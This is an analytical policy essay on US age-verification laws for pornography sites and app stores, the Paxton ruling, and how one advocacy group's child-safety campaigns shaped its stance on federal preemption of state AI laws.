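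In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a 6–3 Supreme Court majority that HB 1181 had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, a test between rational-basis review and strict scrutiny. The law had to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep obscene material from minors includes the ordinary means of doing so, such as asking for proof of age. In his view, adults' right to see the material doesn't include a right to see it without proving their age, so the burden on them was incidental. The Court upheld the law.

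Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She agreed that Texas had a compelling reason to act and thought the law might pass strict scrutiny. But she would have made the state prove that it couldn't protect children equally well with less burden on adults, as the Court had required in earlier cases.

Schweppe and Parshall predicted in 2023 that the Court could well uphold these laws even under *Reno*. They were right about the result, but the Court applied an easier test. In its brief, APP argued that material obscene for minors is unprotected when minors are the audience, and that changes in technology had made the older cases outdated. Both ideas appear in the majority opinion. Texas's lawyers also made similar arguments, so the overlap is not evidence that the brief changed a vote.

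The ruling may not extend far beyond pornography. *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the ruling's impact is limited because no other kind of content is protected for adults but unprotected for minors. An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represented the challengers agrees in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article for the Cato Institute. The Court did not decide whether a state may require age checks for social media or app stores, where most of the content is lawful for children too. It also did not rule on a law that lacks a one-third threshold and so would require age checks on sites with mostly other content.

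### What people searched for afterwards

The most careful study of the laws' effects is *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), by David Lang of Stanford University and his colleagues. They posted it in March 2025 and published it the following January. They used Google Trends, which reports a search term's relative popularity in each state. To estimate what would have happened without a law, they combined states that had none into a "synthetic control", weighted to resemble the state under study before its law took effect. They registered this design in advance, then repeated the analysis with other reasonable choices, producing 3,200 estimates in all.

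Three months after the laws passed, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were 51 percent lower than expected from the comparison. Searches for the largest site that did not comply were 48.1 percent higher than expected, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else, were 23.6 percent higher. The results held across the alternative analyses.

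The first two changes don't cancel out if Pornhub started with more searches than its rival. If there were 100 searches for Pornhub and 60 for its rival before the law, there would be 49 and about 89 after it, so the total would fall from 160 to 138. Lang and colleagues also think overall consumption probably fell. But some of the apparent fall may not be real, because a person who turns on a VPN can disappear from their own state's data and show up in another's.

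The more serious limitation is that Google Trends doesn't divide searches by age, so these numbers can't show how many of the people who stopped searching for Pornhub were minors. Since Pornhub often complied by blocking a whole state, the 51 percent fall also partly measures the effect of shutting out everyone, rather than of age checks that are supposed to stop only minors. Searches are also only a proxy for visits. Lang and colleagues found that searches for the two sites closely tracked estimates of their traffic, but those estimates don't separate children from adults either.

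The laws may do more for younger children than for older teenagers. Surveys put first exposure at around 11 to 13, and a child who comes across a site by accident is less likely to get past a block than a 16-year-old who is determined to see pornography. The search studies can't settle this question. Researchers would need to survey minors before and after a law, or use browsing data from people whose ages they already know.

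George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, found a larger VPN effect in November 2025. He compared weekly Google data from before and after each state's law took effect and found that searches for "VPN" jumped 47 percent in the first week and stayed elevated for about 20 weeks. His result is broadly compatible with the smaller figure from Lang and colleagues, since they measured a different period with a different method.

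Ford's constitutional argument is weaker. He calculates that if adults' rights and the prevention of harm to minors count equally, the laws would have to deter minors at more than 25 times the rate of adults to be justified. He chose that weighting, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law without a calculation like this. He also infers from surveys that minors use VPNs more than adults do, but surveys of general VPN use don't show who made the new searches.

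Schweppe and Parshall listed VPNs and foreign sites among the ways to get around the laws in 2023, so the findings should not have surprised them. They answered that "Incrementalism works", meaning a state should pass an imperfect law and strengthen it later. This is reasonable if the first version does some good, but the search data don't rule out that many teenagers have moved to sites with fewer rules.

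### Privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that age checks force adults to give up their anonymity to see lawful material. A record that ties people's names to the pornography they watch could be used to embarrass or blackmail them, and they have no easy way to find out whether a site has deleted it.

Schweppe replies that the state laws prohibit companies from keeping identifying information for longer than the check requires. He also doubts his opponents' sincerity, asking why people who unlock their iPhones with a facial scan are worried about biometrics. The comparison is weak because Apple's face data stays on the phone, while an online check may send a document or an image to another company.

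APP's fact sheet compares age verification to a bouncer checking ID outside a bar. It adds that 93 percent of pornography sites already leak user data to third parties. If that figure is right, visitors have less privacy to lose than they suppose, but it is also a reason not to give those sites a driving licence. A ban on keeping the data helps, especially if it is enforced with fines, and a specialist contractor can confirm a visitor's age without giving the site their name. The remaining risk depends on whether companies obey the ban, which is hard for outsiders to check.

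### App stores

By 2026 APP was also pressing for age checks in app stores, targeting some of the companies that Schweppe and Parshall had been willing to leave for later. The App Store Accountability Act would make Apple and Google verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Schweppe wrote in March that four states had passed versions of it. According to APP's fact sheet, a court blocked the Texas version, but the Fifth Circuit put that order on hold and let the law take effect.

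This appeals to parents because one check at the app store could replace many separate ones. But it covers far more speech than HB 1181. A 16-year-old would need permission to download a newspaper's app or a Bible app as well as one that carries pornography, and adults would have to verify their ages too. Thomas's reasoning in *Paxton* depends on the material being obscene for minors, so it doesn't automatically apply to app store checks.

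Schweppe concedes that this law is likely to face a constitutional challenge and that "nobody knows how the Supreme Court will rule". He argues that the bill applies to all apps regardless of content, and that courts should treat it as a matter of contracts and parental rights. This argument has some merit, since a download usually involves accepting terms of service, and the law has long limited minors' power to make contracts. But a court would still have to decide whether a state can require a teenager to get a parent's consent before downloading a news app.

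### The SCREEN Act

APP's main federal bill on pornography in 2026 was the SCREEN Act, sponsored by Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Mary Miller of Illinois, both Republicans. It would require sites to verify visitors' ages nationwide, and the FTC would enforce it. Sites would also have to verify the ages of visitors using known VPN addresses, according to Free Speech Coalition's *SCREEN Act (2025)*. That would close the easiest way around a state law, which is to use a VPN to appear to be in another state.

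Age-verification laws are harder to enforce against foreign sites. Schweppe and Parshall wrote in 2023 that a state attorney general would struggle to rein in a site based in Romania, and suggested that the Justice Department could seize domain names or block traffic. The SCREEN Act instead relies on the FTC, which can more easily fine companies that have money or staff in the United States.

Schweppe says the bill is "very similar" to the state laws and therefore constitutional. Many of those laws apply only if a significant portion of a site is pornographic, and EFF pointed out before the Senate committee's vote that the bill had no such threshold. Schweppe and Parshall had wanted to abolish the threshold, partly because they thought a law that ignored pornography on social media was harder to defend in court. Since *Paxton*, the threshold probably makes a law easier to defend on balance,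 because it limits how much other speech the age check affects.

To show public support, Schweppe cited a Cygnal poll from 24–26 February 2026. It found 81 percent in favour of a federal age-verification law for adult websites and 83 percent for app stores. He described the respondents as likely voters, whereas APP's fact sheet calls them "U.S. adults". The questions mentioned the goal of protecting minors but not what users would have to hand over. Still, the fact sheet also cites an April 2025 YouGov poll that found 80 percent support for state laws, so the popularity looks real.

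The House passed an amended version of the SCREEN Act on 29 June 2026 as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The vote was 267–117 (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package does not require platforms to act to prevent certain harms to minors, a "duty of care" that leading senators consider essential.

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee voted 15–13 for its own version of the SCREEN Act, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. Too few senators were in the room for the vote to count. The committee acknowledged in its announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, that it needs to vote again. The Free Speech Coalition claimed a win, and five days later Terry Schilling published "Smut Industry Terrified Of Bill To Keep Kids From Their Sick Products" in The Federalist.

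As of August, the bill had passed one chamber and stalled in a committee of the other. Both chambers must agree on a text before this Congress ends, or supporters will have to start again in the next one. The House vote shows that Democrats will support age checks as part of a larger package, but the committee vote suggests they are much less willing to support the SCREEN Act on its own.

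## How the technology campaigns led to AI policy

Schweppe has written little about AI. His main statement is a newsletter article from March 2026, days after the White House proposed a national AI law. In it, he called the argument for blocking state AI laws "fairly sound" and backed a single federal standard, provided that it included age verification. Although he had worked for years on state pornography laws, he did not join the many social conservatives who defended the states' power to regulate AI.

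### Federal preemption and the 2025 moratorium

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state law can't be enforced if it conflicts with a federal one or if Congress has barred states from regulating the subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to check users' ages against an ID and lets parents sue, and Congress then passes a law that only asks a parent to state the child's age. If the federal law is a floor, companies must still obey the state law, but if it is a ceiling, the ID requirement and the parents' right to sue both disappear. Congress could also block the state law without replacing it, which was the main complaint about the AI moratorium.

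In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter and narrower version in the Senate, then withdrew her support a day later, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. She wanted Congress to pass protections for children before it stopped the states from passing theirs. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

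House Republican leaders considered attaching a similar ban to the annual defence bill that November, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). That attempt had also failed by early December. Schweppe was working at the FTC during both attempts.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to review those laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* calls this "a new and parallel line of attack". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that a particular law was invalid, or rely on powers Congress had already given to a federal agency.

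The order also gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement on "truthful outputs", according to the National Law Review. The theory is that a state law requiring a company to alter its AI model's accurate answers makes the company deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The deadline fell in March 2026, after Schweppe had returned to APP.

### The FTC and companion chatbots

The FTC's most important work on AI and children in this period was an inquiry into companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, confidant or romantic partner. On 11 September 2025 the agency ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test these products for harm to children and enforce age limits. It also asked how they make money from user engagement and what they do with the personal information users share in conversations.

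The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The three sitting commissioners, all Republicans, voted for the inquiry.

Schweppe was advising the chairman at the time, and the subject was close to his earlier work, but this doesn't show that he proposed or helped design the inquiry. He doesn't mention it in *Fund the FTC*, his most detailed account of the agency. The APP letter he reprinted there praises the agency's guidance supporting age-verification technology and a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data, but doesn't mention chatbots.

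The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, gave the FTC another rule to enforce. Platforms must remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Companies had until May 2026 to comply, so enforcement began after Schweppe had left.

### The deal Schweppe wanted

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. The framework "does not change the law" (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but to let states enforce their general laws against AI developers. It also asked for protections for children, including age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use.

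Schweppe endorsed the framework on social media the same day and explained why in his newsletter. He accepted that the United States has an interest in beating China in AI and that 50 sets of rules would overwhelm new companies with compliance costs. He also didn't want to "hand control over AI to left-wing whack jobs in California". He thought the moratorium had failed because Americans want some regulation of AI, especially to protect children.

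His evidence was an OnMessage poll in which 81 percent of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI, while 10 percent thought companies should innovate without restrictions. The poll is a good reason for politicians to avoid a moratorium without guardrails, but it doesn't show whether voters want Congress or their own state to set them.

Schweppe wanted the final law to include the SCREEN Act's age checks for pornography sites and the App Store Accountability Act's checks for app stores. He also asked for "some level of empowerment for parents and protection for kids" on chatbots. This last condition is much less specific than the other two, and a parental-controls menu might satisfy it.

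The framework offered less than Schweppe suggested. He described its recommendation on age assurance as "a federal age verification law", but the White House gave the example of "parental attestation", in which a parent vouches for a child's age. Texas would not accept this method from a pornography site. The recommendation also concerned AI services, so supporters would still have to negotiate to get the two bills he wanted into the package. Schweppe acknowledged that the substance of the eventual bill was "up in the air".

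The White House also advised Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. That advice is in tension with the model pornography law Schweppe wrote in 2023, which let families sue for punitive damages. He said that someone could quibble with the framework's language, but that he would not. The article's main message was "We just have to make deals," so he may have thought it unwise to object during negotiations.

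Earlier that month, before the framework came out, Schweppe had written that APP would be happy to endorse a national privacy law like the one Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Senator Maria Cantwell proposed in 2024, which would have replaced most state privacy laws. The two articles suggest that he will trade state authority for a federal law he likes rather than defend it on principle.

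### The conservative case for one standard

The best argument for a national standard is that AI models cross state lines. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, pointed out that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and run it in a third, as MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported. He considered this interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. A company can't easily train a separate model for every state, so the strictest large state could set the rules for everybody. Conservatives in Texas would then live under choices made in California by people they can't vote against.

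Supporters also worry about cost and competition with China. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* warns that states have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and asks for temporary preemption while Congress develops a lasting framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* makes an argument better suited to Schweppe, that age-verification laws are among the hardest to implement state by state. VPN searches rose after states passed their pornography laws, which lends this argument some support.

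These arguments are stronger for some rules than for others. There is a reasonable case for a national rule on how to train a model, because such a rule affects the product everywhere. There is much less need for a national rule on whether a chatbot may flirt with a 14-year-old, since that kind of rule is easier to apply one state at a time. Pornography sites, for example, already check ages in some states and not in others.

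Schweppe makes no such distinction. He accepts the general case and asks for child-safety laws in return. Some other social conservatives wanted more. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) argues that broad preemption would also need a duty of care for online platforms and a right to sue chatbot companies. Neither was among the conditions Schweppe named in March.

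APP did not sign the main conservative letter supporting preemption, which Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) reproduces with its signatories. The Center for American Principles, which is on the list, is a different organisation. APP's absence doesn't show that it opposed preemption. The letter is dated 28 January, just over seven weeks before the White House offered the child-safety provisions that won Schweppe over.

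Two of the signatories appear in Schweppe's article. One is Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another former FTC official, with whom Schweppe says he often disagrees. The other is Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, an industry-backed group. Leamer and Sacks both reposted Schweppe's endorsement, which explicitly interpreted the framework as including age verification. Schweppe took this as a sign that "Age verification is in." The reposts show that Leamer and Sacks welcomed his support, but don't commit them to a bill.

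### What carried over from the earlier campaigns

APP itself connects AI to its work on pornography. On 30 April 2026 it praised the Senate Judiciary Committee for approving the GUARD Act, a bill from Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut). The bill would make chatbots verify users' ages, bar minors from AI companions and penalise companies that expose children to sexual or manipulative content. In American Principles Project's *APP Praises Senate Judiciary Committee for Advancing the GUARD Act* (2026), Terry Schilling warned of "explicit content, manipulative conversations, and other dangers", and the group listed the bill alongside the SCREEN Act and the App Store Accountability Act.

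Sexual content from companion chatbots raises the same problem as online pornography, but emotional manipulation is a separate problem and harder to regulate. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks because the material they covered was obscene for minors, and most of what a companion chatbot tells a lonely teenager is not obscene. A ban on companion chatbots would also give parents less say than the App Store Accountability Act, which would let a parent approve the download. APP doesn't discuss either issue in its release.

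The use of state law may be a second connection, but this is an inference, and Schweppe's March article is evidence against it. States passed age-verification laws while Congress did nothing, and they are now doing something similar with AI. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that states were examining how chatbots interact with children while federal legislation stalled. But when Schweppe wrote about pornography in March, he presented the 25 state laws as a model for Congress, whereas his writing about AI presented state laws mostly as a burden.

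APP's own history contains a good argument against his position. If Congress had reserved online age checks for itself in 2021, Louisiana could not have passed the first state law, and the Supreme Court would not have had a Texas law to uphold. The federal bill that Schweppe now supports exists largely because states could experiment first. He could answer that Congress is now ready to act on children and AI, so state experiments are less necessary, but the strength of that answer would depend on what Congress passed.

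The other possible connection is distrust of corporate immunity. In 2020 Schweppe objected that Section 230 gave companies legal protection without requiring anything in return. A moratorium without federal rules would have had a similar flaw, and his demand for child-safety laws in exchange for preemption resembles the bargain he proposed then. Schweppe doesn't make this comparison. APP's GUARD Act release comes closest, with a line about "holding AI developers accountable", but it mentions neither Section 230 nor immunity.

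Section 230 may not protect companies from liability for what their chatbots write. If a chatbot composes a sexual message to a child, the company can't easily claim that someone else provided it. Justice Gorsuch suggested during the *Gonzalez* argument in 2023 that AI-generated text could fall outside the law's protection. A company would have a better defence if its chatbot only quoted a website, and many cases fall in between, such as a summary that introduces an error.

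Hawley and Blumenthal tried to settle the question in 2023 with a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it didn't pass. If courts also decide that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI, AI companies won't have the protection from liability that the 1996 law gives social networks, and preemption will matter more to them. Preemption under the White House framework still wouldn't give them full immunity, because parents could bring ordinary negligence claims under general state law.

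### From June to December 2026

Two versions of preemption were under discussion in June. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording appears to leave room for many state laws on how chatbots interact with children.

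Blackburn was meanwhile negotiating with the White House over the kind of trade Schweppe had recommended. Her package would include the App Store Accountability Act and the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that the package would in return preempt state AI laws, but only on subjects it covered. That limit answers the objection about a gap in protection better than the 2025 moratorium did. However, state child safety laws would be the most exposed to preemption, so children's protection would depend heavily on how strong the federal replacements were.

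Some supporters of preemption thought this was too much to concede. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, described the deal as a plan to "trade free expression online for free markets". APP did not join that argument publicly. On 10 June it urged House leaders to include the SCREEN Act and the App Store Accountability Act in any child-safety package, but took no position on preemption, according to its *Child Safety, Age Verification Take Center Stage in House* (2026). The two requests match the specific conditions in Schweppe's March article, though APP offered nothing in exchange.

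The administration kept up its pressure on the states. In July, a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

By the end of November Congress was considering a federal floor, while the technology industry still wanted a single rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption at an event in early December. A federal floor would not protect companies from stricter state laws, so it would remove the main thing Schweppe had expected them to accept in return for age verification.
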